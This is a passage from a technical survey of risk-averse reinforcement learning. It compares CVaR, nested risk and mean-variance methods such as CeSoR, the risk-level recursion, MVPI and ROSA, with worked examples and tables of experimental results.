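Some designers want to maximise the average return while keeping the tail above a fixed floor. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, developed gradient methods that combine the mean with CVaR and tested them on an optimal stopping problem. Prashanth's *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) used policy gradients for both the objective and the constraint.

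The fullest treatment is by Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. In terms of rewards, their agent maximises E[G] subject to CVaR(H) ≥ c, where H is the total of a second reward, such as one for safety, and c is the floor. They replace the constraint by

b − E[(b − H)⁺]/α ≥ c

and optimise over b as well as the policy. The left-hand side never exceeds CVaR(H), so a policy that satisfies this inequality for any b also satisfies the original constraint. A badly chosen threshold can make the constraint too strict but never too lax.

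The next step is to turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price λ ≥ 0:

E[G] + λ( b − E[(b − H)⁺]/α − c ).

The algorithm adjusts the policy and b to increase this expression, and raises λ whenever the policy violates the constraint. For fixed b and λ, the agent faces an ordinary problem with the usual rewards during the episode and a final penalty of λ/α times the shortfall in H. The agent needs to know how much of b the second reward has covered so far, so the state must again include a budget.

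Chow and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for this larger state and use it in several actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). The critic allows updates during an episode. A simpler version of their method waits for complete episodes and uses a policy on the original state. They prove that both kinds of algorithm converge to locally optimal policies in finite MDPs. In an advertising problem, the constrained algorithms kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target.

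By 2015, reinforcement learning had a method that combined the augmented state with a learned value function. It needed extra tuning because its convergence proof requires the threshold, the policy and λ to change at different speeds. Tamar and colleagues had already criticised an earlier method with three learning rates because the slowest rate determines how long training takes.

### What an algorithm misses when it looks only at failures

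The direct gradient wastes most of its data. At α = 0.05, it gives 950 of 1,000 episodes a weight of zero and estimates the update from the other 50. In the augmented problem, subtracting the average reward as a baseline recovers a little information from those 950 episodes, but it gives them all the same positive weight, whether they barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it.

More seriously, the discarded episodes may be the only ones that contain a good strategy. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success and demonstrate it in a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total loss of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and deducts a random penalty that averages 32 points. The expected penalty is 6.4 points, less than the loss from the extra steps on the long path, so the short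 path has the higher mean, but the long path has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05.

Early in training, about 70 per cent of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10 per cent by the long one. With the direct gradient, the agent learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50 per cent, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5 per cent, so the algorithm never learned from them. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches were those in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target, all of which returned −32.

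If every return in the tail equals q̂, every weight Gᵢ − q̂ is zero and the gradient vanishes. Greenberg and colleagues say a policy has a β-tail barrier if its lowest returns are all equal up to the β-quantile. When β is greater than α, small changes to the policy cannot change its CVaR, so the policy is on a plateau.

They also prove that sampling noise is unlikely to rescue it. If a policy has a β-tail barrier with β > α, the probability that the algorithm sees past it within n updates is at most

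n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

The proof starts with a single batch. q̂ exceeds the flat level only if at least a fraction 1 − α of the sampled returns lie above that level, but the expected fraction is at most 1 − β. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expectation, the probability that this happens is at most exp(−2N(β − α)²). Otherwise the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the same bound applies to the next batch. Adding the bounds for n batches gives the result.

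For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the bound is below 10⁻⁷ even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely, because their quantile estimates are more accurate. The bound is of little use for a barrier only slightly wider than α. At β = 0.10 and the same batch size, it exceeds 1 after eight updates. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps. The optimiser in the maze experiment used some momentum, but not enough to overcome the barrier.

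In principle, one way to escape the plateau is to choose a different threshold b in the augmented problem. With b = −32, neither staying put nor anything better has a shortfall, so the gradient is zero. With b = −10, staying put has a shortfall of 22 and an episode on the long path usually has none, so the gradient is nonzero. The plateau arises because the algorithm sets its threshold to the VaR of the current policy. The alternating search in the two-stage example got stuck at b = 0.5 for the same reason.

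### Soft risk and harder training conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, keeps the direct gradient but changes which episodes it uses. It has two parts.

The first is a soft risk schedule. Training starts with α′ = 1, which includes every episode, so successful strategies influence the policy early on. The schedule lowers α′ linearly to the target α over the first 80 per cent of training. With a target of 0.05, the update still uses the worst 41 per cent of episodes halfway through training. However, the early policy is close to risk-neutral, and by the time α′ is small, the policy may no longer produce the safe strategy.

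The second part is a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common in training. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general technique for sampling rare events, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 20 per cent of the episodes under the original conditions and the rest from an adjustable distribution.
2. Find the episodes with the lowest returns, typically about a fifth of the batch at first.
3. Refit the adjustable distribution to the conditions in those episodes.
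4. Weight each episode by how likely its conditions were originally, relative to how likely they are under the sampler.

If, for instance, the sampler raised the frequency of guards from 20 to 60 per cent, an episode with a guard would get a weight of 1/3 and one without a guard a weight of 2. If the sampler could draw exactly from the worst fraction α of episodes, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its usual value. This would fully make up for the discarded data, but a real sampler achieves only part of the reduction.

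The table gives the test results in the maze. QR-DQN is a method that learns the whole distribution of returns for each action.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
| Direct CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, using CVaR only to choose actions after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, using CVaR in training as well | −32 | −32 |
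| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The direct gradient achieved a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, but only by never reaching the target. CeSoR took the long path and lost just 2 points of mean return. Neither of its parts succeeded alone. The soft schedule led to the short path, and the sampler did not reduce the algorithm's blindness. Starting the direct gradient from a trained risk-neutral policy also led to the short path.

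Greenberg and colleagues say the sampler keeps the policy risk-averse while the schedule is still lenient. But the weights in step 4 cancel the oversampling on average, so the sampler should not change the objective. It probably helps by making estimates of what happens under bad conditions more precise, and perhaps also through the limits of 1/5 and 5 on the weights.

In the driving task, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. The leading car chooses a new action 20 times per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4 per cent of episodes contain an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent compared with the baselines. It kept a larger distance and avoided the rare collisions of the risk-neutral policy. The direct gradient did worse than the risk-neutral policy even on CVaR.

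The third task is to allocate between three and ten servers to user requests over an hour. Both servers and waiting users add to the cost. A new server takes two minutes to start, and a sudden peak in demand occurs on average once in 72 episodes. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44 per cent below that of the risk-neutral policy and 17 per cent below that of the direct gradient. Its average cost was 7 per cent above that of the risk-neutral policy and 33 per cent below that of the direct gradient. The direct gradient ran eight servers all the time, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more when a peak arrived.

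These are large improvements, but the confidence intervals in the training curves come from resampling episodes rather than repeating the training, so they do not show how much results vary between runs. CeSoR's convergence guarantee also assumes continuous returns, which excludes the flat tails that motivated the method.

The main practical limit is that the sampler needs some control over the environment's randomness. In these tasks it could set the guard's frequency and average toll, the leading car's action probabilities and the frequency of demand peaks. It requires no advance knowledge of which settings are dangerous, and partial control can be enough. A developer with a simulator often has such control, and someone collecting real driving data can at least choose the roads and the hours. An agent cannot use the sampler if nobody can adjust its environment, and the soft schedule alone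 was not enough in the maze.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues looked for a remedy that works without such control. Their starting point is that many tasks call for caution only in some states. A driver on an empty motorway, for example, can drive as a risk-neutral driver would. They build the policy from two parts:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s).

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The direct CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. An offline method, which learns from stored data, trains πⁿ on every episode collected so far, including those the direct gradient discards. The risk-neutral policy also steers the agent towards high returns early on, which can raise the worst returns when they are all stuck at the same minimum.

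In their version of the maze, each step costs 1 point and the goal earns 10. One square on the shortest route adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1 and 50 episodes per update, the direct gradient was zero most of the time and the method learned nothing useful, whereas the mixture learned the longer, safe route. The comparison favours the mixture because Luo and colleagues gave it the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance. After training, the mixture relied on π′ mainly near the start, where the two routes diverge.

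In the other main tasks, the mixture learned its risk-neutral part during training. Each task has a noisy region that a cautious agent should avoid. Each curve is the average of ten training runs.

| Task | α | Episodes per update (in the tail) | Direct CVaR gradient | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, noise on the right half of the ground | 0.1 | 30 (3) | lands left less reliably | usually lands left, with a return close to risk-neutral REINFORCE |
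| Inverted pendulum, noise beyond a set position | 0.2 | 30 (6) | learns to avoid the noise | learns to avoid the noise |
| Two-legged robot, noise in one direction | 0.2 | 15 (3) | stays near the start | moves away from the noise |
| Four-legged robot, noise in one direction | 0.2 | 15 (3) | stays near the start | moves away from the noise |

Two distributional methods for CVaR generally did poorly on these tasks. Luo and colleagues also ran the mixture on the driving task, at α = 0.05 with 80 episodes per update. CeSoR learned fastest and ended slightly ahead, as expected, since it can control the leading car. The mixture beat the direct gradient on both the mean and CVaR. Adding the soft risk schedule to the mixture sped up early learning but did not raise the final mean.

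The method assumes that the risk-neutral policy is right in most states, and Luo and colleagues did not test tasks that violate this assumption. The result also depends on how good πⁿ is away from the route it usually takes. When they trained a risk-neutral network for the lunar lander first and then froze it, the mixture produced a worse risk-averse policy. They suspect that the network had been trained on too few states along the cautious route.

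The mixture is also still a Markov policy, because w, π′ and πⁿ depend only on the current state. It therefore cannot reach the best CVaR in the two-stage example.

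## 2015 to 2025: shortcuts that optimise something else

The budget makes the reduction exact, but it delays the reward and adds a variable whose range depends on the problem. Since 2015, researchers have tried several ways to optimise CVaR step by step without the budget. Many of the resulting algorithms maximise something other than static CVaR.

### Carrying a risk level instead of a budget

CVaR has a second formula, called its dual. Imagine an opponent who can change the probabilities of the outcomes before anyone takes the average. The opponent multiplies each probability by a weight ξ between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to one. CVaR is the lowest average the opponent can reach:

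CVaR_α[G] = min over ξ of E[ξG].

With the ten returns used earlier and α = 0.2, the opponent multiplies the probabilities of −40 and −10 by 5 and all the others by 0, which gives −25 as before.

The opponent can also work one step at a time, by reweighting the possible next states s′ first and the outcomes within each of them afterwards:

CVaR_α[G] = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}[G given s′].

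The risk level changes from α to αξ(s′) because the weight already placed on s′ counts towards the limit of 1/α. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the opponent multiplies the probability of reaching B by 10, which raises the risk level there from 0.1 to 1. At level 1 the agent considers only the mean, so it goes left, as planned.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this decomposition into an algorithm for choosing actions. They add the current risk level y to the state and compute

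V(s, y) = max over a of min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) [ r + γV(s′, yξ(s′)) ].

The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of values works for every problem. The solution also seemed to contain the best policy for every α at once, which the budget method offers too. Many researchers adopted the risk-level method, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

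### Why the recursion can promise too much

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the recursion can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is. In its counterexample, α = 0.5 and the episode starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. State s₂ always pays 10. In s₁, action a₁ pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while a₂ always pays 0.

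Let p be the probability of s₁ after the opponent's reweighting. The opponent can choose any p from 0 to 1, and the risk level in s₁ is then also p. The table gives the resulting average for each action at the values of p that matter.

| p | Average with a₁ | Average with a₂ | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of an action is its lowest average as p varies, which is −14 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The recursion instead takes the higher of the two averages at each p and then the lowest of these, which gives 4, a value that no policy achieves.

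The mistake is to swap a maximum with a minimum. The agent first commits to a policy, and CVaR then applies the worst reweighting for that policy. In the recursion, however, the action in s₁ can depend on the opponent's choice of p, because the risk level reveals it. The budget method avoids this problem because it swaps two maximisations, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their result does not affect it.

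The recursion can also choose a bad action. In a second example, again with α = 0.5, it computes a CVaR of 100 for a policy whose actual CVaR is 0, while another action would give 50. That action is the only optimal one for α between 0.375 and 0.6875, yet the recursion never selects it. Changing the rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and similar failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

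Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain what goes wrong in this second example. The episode passes through s₁ half the time, and these are the worst episodes under the chosen policy. The correct reweighting doubles their probability, which raises the risk level in s₁ from 0.5 to 1. But at level 1 the policy would take a different action, with a high mean, so that reweighting doesn't lower the value the recursion computes, and the recursion leaves the level at 0.5. The policy then takes the cautious action a₂, and the predicted value of 100 is the plain average over both branches.

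For finite problems and deterministic policies, Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion never gives a policy a value below its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also show that in some problems, no single rule based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every α. In the same example, the optimal policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach s₁ with a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each α, although whether this would always avoid the error is still an open question.

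The failure does not occur in every problem. In the two-stage example, the recursion gives the correct value of 0.75. If the opponent puts all the weight on a first reward of 0, the risk level in s₂ is 0.5 after that reward and 0 after a reward of 1. The agent then takes a₁ after a reward of 0 and a₂ after a reward of 1, which is optimal. A successful test on a small problem is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

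### Fixed policies and value-at-risk

The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy. If the actions do not depend on the risk level, the opponent's choices cannot change them, and there is no maximum to swap with the minimum. A designer can use the decomposition to calculate the CVaR of a Markov policy that another algorithm has found.

A similar decomposition does allow a designer to optimise VaR. A return level z is achievable if the probability of falling below it is at most α, and the designer can divide α among the next states. With two equally likely states and α = 0.1, one state might have a risk level of 0.2 and the other 0, or both might have 0.1. Each division has a lowest VaR among the next states, and the VaR of the whole return is the highest of these lowest values.

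The policy and the division of the allowance are both chosen to maximise the result, so the order of the two choices does not matter. The remaining minimum is over states, which causes no trouble because the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Hau and colleagues prove that the method is exact for VaR, correcting some technical errors in an earlier version. The method is also the basis for a nested equation for quantiles that later methods use. The designer still has to accept that VaR does not measure how bad the returns below it are.

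Decomposition works less well for entropic value-at-risk, another coherent risk measure, than for CVaR. A decomposition proposed in 2022 overestimates the risk measure even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues derive a correct version for evaluation, but it also fails when used to choose actions.

### Choosing the best CVaR at every state

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution Z(s, a) of the remaining return after taking action a in state s. Since CVaR can be read directly from this distribution, a risk-averse version seems to need only a small change:

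1. After taking action a in state s, observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Find the action a′ for which Z(s′, a′) has the highest CVaR at level α.
3. Move the estimate Z(s, a) towards the distribution of r + γZ(s′, a′).

This uses every step of every episode, and Wang and colleagues credit such methods with state-of-the-art empirical results. But the algorithm applies the same α in every state and ignores the rewards already received. In s₂ of the two-stage example, the remaining return has a CVaR of 0 under a₁ and 0.5 under a₂, so the algorithm always chooses a₂ and gets a static CVaR of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

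Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the algorithm can fail to optimise either static or nested CVaR. For example, let α = 0.5, and let the agent first choose between a sure 3 and a game. In the game, two fair coin flips each pay 0 or 10. The agent then reaches a final state where it can take a sure 2 or a gamble that pays 0 or 8 with equal probability.

| Policy | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
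| Take the sure 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Play the game, then always take the sure 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Play the game, then gamble only if both flips paid 0 | 8 | 0 |

In the final state, the sure payment has a CVaR of 2 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the algorithm takes the payment. At the start, it compares the sure 3 with the full distribution of the game's return, which has a CVaR of 7, so it plays. The resulting policy, shown in the middle row, is not the best by either measure.

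Wang and colleagues note that the algorithm can diverge in some MDPs because it is not consistent with any Bellman equation. Under an ordinary Bellman equation, improving the value of a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one, but here it can. In Gagne and Dayan's example, switching from left to right at B raises the CVaR there from −2 to 0 but lowers the CVaR at A from 0.7 to 0.

Lim and Malik's fix restores a running threshold, which the agent updates after each reward. The agent then compares actions by their expected shortfall below that threshold instead of by their CVaR at a fixed α. However, the method still learns only one distribution for each original state and action. That distribution describes a single way of continuing the episode, but the best continuation may depend on the threshold.

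The guarantee therefore assumes that some optimal policy is Markov in the original problem. In that case, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, the distributions learned for the Markov policy are enough to recover the optimal history-dependent policy. The two-stage example violates this assumption because it has no optimal Markov policy. The assumption is also hard to check in advance, because checking it requires knowing something about the solution.

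Trajectory Q-learning avoids the assumption by letting both the policy and the learned distributions depend on the full history. Wang and colleagues accept that it converges to the optimal policy, but say it can need a lot of data, computation and memory.

### Nested risk as an objective in its own right

Nested risk does have a proper recursion:

V(s) = max over a of ρ(r + γV(s′)).

Unlike the greedy distributional method, this approach summarises everything after the next step in the single number V(s′). A higher V(s′) can never lower V(s), since a sensible risk measure never gives a worse value when an outcome improves. The agent can therefore choose the best action in each state separately, and a Markov policy is optimal.

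The dual formula shows how this objective differs from static CVaR. Under static CVaR, the opponent can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/α, whereas under nested CVaR it can apply a factor of up to 1/α at every step. With α = 0.05, the maximum factor is 20 for a whole episode under static CVaR, but 400 over just two steps under nested CVaR.

This can make an agent far too cautious. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. The static CVaR is about 46, because high and low rewards largely cancel out over the episode. The nested CVaR is 0, so an agent that maximises it would give up the whole episode for a guaranteed reward of 1.

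Maximising nested CVaR can also lead to a riskier choice. At α = 0.5, the earlier example of two steps that each pay 0 or 10 has a static CVaR of 5 but a nested CVaR of 0. A single draw that pays −4 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75 has a CVaR of 1 by either measure. An agent that maximises nested CVaR therefore chooses the draw, even though only the draw can lead to a loss.

Nested CVaR can even be higher than static CVaR, and so understate the risk of loss. With the same α, suppose the first step leads with equal probability to a state that pays 0 or to one that pays −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.75. Each state has a CVaR of 0, so the nested CVaR is 0. The static CVaR is −2.5, because the worst half of all episodes contains every −10 and otherwise only zeros. An agent that maximises nested CVaR would therefore prefer this gamble to a sure loss of 1,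 which has a better static CVaR of −1.

In the two-stage example, nested CVaR at α = 0.25 assigns values of 0 to a₁ and 0.5 to a₂ in s₂, so the agent always chooses a₂ and again gets a static CVaR of 0.5.

The best argument for nested risk is time consistency. An agent that recalculates its nested risk in the middle of an episode still chooses its original plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. A designer who requires the risk measure itself to be time-consistent must therefore use nested risk. The budget gives a weaker kind of consistency, in which the agent keeps to its plan because it remembers its starting threshold.

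Nested risk is also closely related to robust planning, where an opponent can change the environment's transition probabilities at each step. Nested risk may therefore suit a designer who distrusts the model at every step, or a business that must pass a risk check every quarter. But Muni and colleagues note that the resulting policies tend to be harder to interpret.

### A threshold at every step

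Objectives with stepwise risk can also be reduced to risk-neutral learning. Yu and Shen did this in 2022 for a measure that adds up the expected risks of the individual steps, with each step's risk a weighted mixture of the mean and CVaR. Their reduction enlarges the action space. In its simplest form, the agent chooses a threshold η together with each action, and the learning algorithm replaces the reward r by

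(1 − λ)r + λ[ η − (η − r)⁺/α ],

where λ sets the weight on CVaR. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the best η turns the expected value of the square brackets into the CVaR of that step's reward. The agent maximises over both η and the action, so an ordinary algorithm can choose them together. The new rewards arrive at every step, and there is no outer search for a threshold.

This works because the measure adds the risks of separate steps. The same trick would not work directly for the fully nested recursion, because V(s′) is inside the risk measure and therefore inside the positive part, so the total would no longer be a sum of rewards.

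The sum of separate risks can understate a rare disaster that unfolds slowly. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of entering a state where it loses 1 point per step for 100 steps. Static CVaR at α = 0.01 is −100. With the reward above and λ = 1, the total is only −1, because each loss is certain once the agent is in that state, and the total simply weights these losses by the 1 per cent chance of getting there. In the two-stage example, this objective with λ = 1 again selects a₂.

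### Learning distributions with a budget

Distributional learning can optimise static CVaR if the learned distributions also depend on the budget. Ávila Pires and colleagues developed a general theory of this in 2025, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes and extends it. The state includes a "stock" c, which is the budget with its sign reversed. After a reward r, the stock becomes c′ = (c + r)/γ. For each pair (s, c), the algorithm learns the distribution of the remaining return G and chooses the action that gives the best distribution of c + G.

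At every step t, the starting stock plus the full return equals γᵗ times the current stock plus the remaining return. The agent can therefore judge the whole episode from its current position. The method is valid for an objective that satisfies two conditions:

- Multiplying all outcomes by γ must not change which distribution is preferred.
- If one distribution is preferred to another in each of several cases, it must also be preferred when those cases are mixed together with fixed probabilities.

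CVaR at a fixed α fails the second condition. In the earlier gambling example, the sure 2 has the higher CVaR after an opening reward of 0, but gambling at that point raises the CVaR of the whole episode. The greedy distributional method makes the mistake of choosing the sure 2.

Expected shortfall satisfies both conditions. The algorithm therefore chooses the action with the highest expected value of min(c + G, 0), which is minus the shortfall. A search over the starting stock then maximises CVaR. In the two-stage example, the best starting stock is −1.5. The stock stays at −1.5 after a reward of 0, where a₁ leaves the smaller shortfall, and rises to −0.5 after a reward of 1, where a₂ leaves none. The resulting policy has the optimal CVaR of 0.75.

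Entropic risk and mean-variance fail the first condition under discounting, because their rankings depend on the scale of the outcomes. Moghimi and colleagues remove that condition for episodes of known length by learning a separate distribution for each time step. Their version covers optimised certainty equivalents, the family of risk measures that includes CVaR, and allows non-exponential discounting. It still needs a grid search over the starting stock.

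## 2018 to 2022: one recipe for any risk-neutral algorithm

Many of the methods above need a learner built specially for risk, such as one that tracks whole return distributions. Another line of work used an ordinary risk-neutral learner and changed only the states and rewards it received. This work began with variance, where the obstacle is a single squared term, and by 2022 it had produced a method that also covers CVaR.

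### Replacing the squared mean with an extra number

A mean-variance objective favours a high average return and penalises its variance:

E[G] − λ Var(G) = E[G] − λE[G²] + λ(E[G])².

The constant λ ≥ 0 sets the degree of caution. The first two terms are ordinary averages over episodes, but the last is the square of an average. Its gradient contains the product E[G]∇E[G], and estimating both factors from the same episode biases the result. Earlier algorithms instead maintained running estimates, which required several learning rates that were hard to tune.

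Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, removed the square with the identity

x² = max over y of (2xy − y²).

The maximum is at y = x, because x² − (2xy − y²) = (x − y)², which is never negative. With x = E[G], the objective becomes

max over y of { E[(1 + 2λy)G − λG²] − λy² }.

This has the same structure as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with y in the role of the threshold b. For a fixed y, optimising the policy means maximising an ordinary average, and for a fixed policy, the best y is its mean return. After every episode, the algorithm moves y towards the return just observed, then takes a REINFORCE step with (1 + 2λy)G − λG² in place of G.

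Liu and colleagues prove that this method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best policy. They note that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. They test the method on three small financial problems, choosing λ for each algorithm by grid search. The table gives the mean return, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Portfolio | Share option | Optimal stopping |
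|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 29.17 (1.18) | 0.2477 (0.0092) | −1.477 (0.0075) |
| Mean-variance gradient of 2012 | 28.58 (0.86) | 0.2240 (0.0069) | −2.855 (0.0042) |
| Liu and colleagues | 29.75 (0.33) | 0.2478 (0.0048) | −1.477 (0.0046) |

Compared with the plain policy gradient, the new method cut the standard deviation by 40 to 72 per cent without lowering the mean.

Variance is a poor measure of tail risk, however, because it also penalises unusually good returns. The new reward is a parabola in G that peaks at y + 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1 and a mean return of 4, the peak is at 9, so a return of 20 scores the same as a return of −2. An agent with this objective would even refuse a free one-in-ten chance of winning 100, which CVaR would never score below zero. The chance has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so it scores 10 − 0.1 × 900 = −80.

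### The variance of single-step rewards

*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) measures risk by the variance of the individual rewards rather than the variance of the whole return. Its main example is a bank that has to keep its daily profits steady as well as its year-end profit.

Let R be the reward at a randomly chosen step, where step t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. Its mean is (1 − γ)E[G], so maximising E[R] is the same as maximising the expected return. Its variance is the reward volatility, and the objective is

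E[R] − λ Var(R).

Low volatility guarantees a low variance of the return, because

Var(G) ≤ Var(R)/(1 − γ)².

The quantity (1 − γ)G is a weighted average of the rewards in an episode. The squared deviation of an average is at most the average of the squared deviations, and taking expectations of both sides gives the bound. The bound can be very loose, since it multiplies the volatility by 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

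The converse fails because a share price can swing all day and close where it opened, which gives high volatility but no variance in the final result. Volatility also cannot distinguish independent setbacks from a lasting disaster. If each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the volatility is 0.25 whether each reward depends on a new coin toss or a single toss decides them all. With a single toss, half of all episodes earn nothing, while with separate tosses the good and bad steps largely cancel out. A designer who cares about the worst episodes needs to know which case applies.

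The advantage of volatility is that the objective can be written as the expected value of a per-step reward, R − λ(R − E[R])². This reward contains E[R], which changes whenever the policy does, so a standard algorithm cannot treat the reward as fixed. Bisi and colleagues therefore derived a new policy gradient and a version of TRPO for this objective.

*Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* made the special derivation unnecessary by using the same identity as Liu and colleagues. Its method, MVPI, alternates between two steps:

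1. Set y to the average reward per step under the current policy.
2. Improve the policy with any risk-neutral algorithm, using r − λr² + 2λyr as the reward.

The state stays the same because each square applies to a single reward and the objective is a sum over steps. The method needs no budget, and the agent receives the new reward at every step.

If each step finds an exact maximum, the alternation never lowers the objective, because the new policy does at least as well as the old one at the current y, and re-estimating y cannot lower the value. The alternation can still miss the best policy. Suppose an agent can choose between receiving 0 at every step and receiving 10 at every step, with λ = 1. Neither option has any volatility, so 10 is better. If the agent starts with 0, then y = 0 and the new reward for choosing 10 is 10 − 100 = −90, because the reward penalises the squared deviation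 from the old average. The agent therefore keeps choosing 0. If intermediate payments were available, the agent could move up through them, but only in steps of 1/(2λ) = 0.5.

The experiments combined MVPI with TD3, a risk-neutral algorithm that also learns from stored experience. They used eight simulated robot tasks, with random noise added to the actions, a million training steps, ten runs and λ = 1. Compared with plain TD3, the combination reduced the variance of the return by 71 per cent and the mean by 3 per cent on the one-legged Hopper. On the two-legged Walker, it reduced the variance by 88 per cent but also the mean by 55 per cent.

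MVPI beat TD3 on six of the eight tasks by the paper's measure, the mean of the return minus its variance. On most of these six tasks, the percentage improvement in this measure is within about one point of the percentage fall in variance, so the mean has little effect on the measure. The measure also does not show whether the worst episodes improved.

Despite extensive tuning, methods that penalise the variance of the whole return improved during training on only one task. The paper suggests that the G² term makes their updates too noisy and concludes that the variance of single rewards is easier to optimise. But these methods also used much simpler optimisers. A fairer test would optimise the whole-return objective with an algorithm such as TRPO.

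### A common form for several risk measures

That is what Bisi and colleagues did in their 2022 paper. They begin by writing several risk measures in one form. In terms of rewards, the designer solves

max over b of { g(b) + max over π of E[f(G, b)] },

where the functions f and g depend on the risk measure.

| Risk measure | f(G, b) | g(b) | Best b for a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | −(b − G)⁺/α | b | VaR |
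| Expected utility | U(G) | 0 | none needed |
| Entropic risk, with caution β > 0 | −e^(−βG) | 0 | none needed |
| Mean-variance | (1 + 2λb)G − λG² | −λb² | mean return |

Mean-volatility has the same f and g as mean-variance, with the single-step reward R in place of G.

Each row follows from a formula given earlier. The first row uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and the last uses Liu and colleagues' with y renamed b. Entropic risk is −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)], which rises exactly when E[e^(−βG)] falls, so the logarithm can be left out. The two maximisations can be swapped for the same reason as with CVaR. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey from control theory, makes the same swap for a general class of risk measures of this form.

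To solve the inner problem, Bisi and colleagues use the augmented problem of Bäuerle and Rieder, with f(G, b) as the final reward.

### The ROSA loop

The resulting algorithm is ROSA, short for Risk-averse policy Optimization by State Augmentation. It repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Choose the b that maximises g(b) plus the batch average of f(G, b). For CVaR this is the VaR of the batch, and for mean-variance it is the average return.
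3. Relabel the episodes. Add the reward so far and the discount weight to every state, set all rewards to zero and pay f(G, b) at the end.
4. Pass the relabelled episodes to a risk-neutral algorithm, which makes one or more updates to the policy.

ROSA for mean-variance reduces to the method of Liu and colleagues when the last step uses REINFORCE, and ROSA for CVaR then gives the direct gradient on a larger state. The benefit comes from replacing REINFORCE with other risk-neutral algorithms. Bisi and colleagues used TRPO, PPO, SAC and DDPG, the last two of which reuse stored experience from earlier policies.

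The choice of risk measure affects how much the learner learns from each batch. With CVaR at α = 0.2 and the ten returns used earlier, only the episode that returned −40 gets a nonzero reward, whereas with mean-variance the reward depends on the return in every episode.

Changing b after each batch also changes the reward the algorithm maximises. TRPO and PPO still work fairly well because they learn from fresh episodes, but SAC and DDPG may train on old episodes whose reward labels reflect an outdated b. Bisi and colleagues suggest storing the original rewards and relabelling each episode when the algorithm reuses it. They also suggest giving the policy b as an input, so that it can carry over what it learned at earlier thresholds. For CVaR, Bäuerle and Ott's budget already serves as such an input. The final reward depends only on the budget, so changing b changes only the episode's starting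 state.

The delayed reward makes credit assignment harder. Bisi and colleagues expected the delay to affect TRPO and PPO least, because their implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which combines value predictions from several steps to evaluate an action.

### Two toy problems

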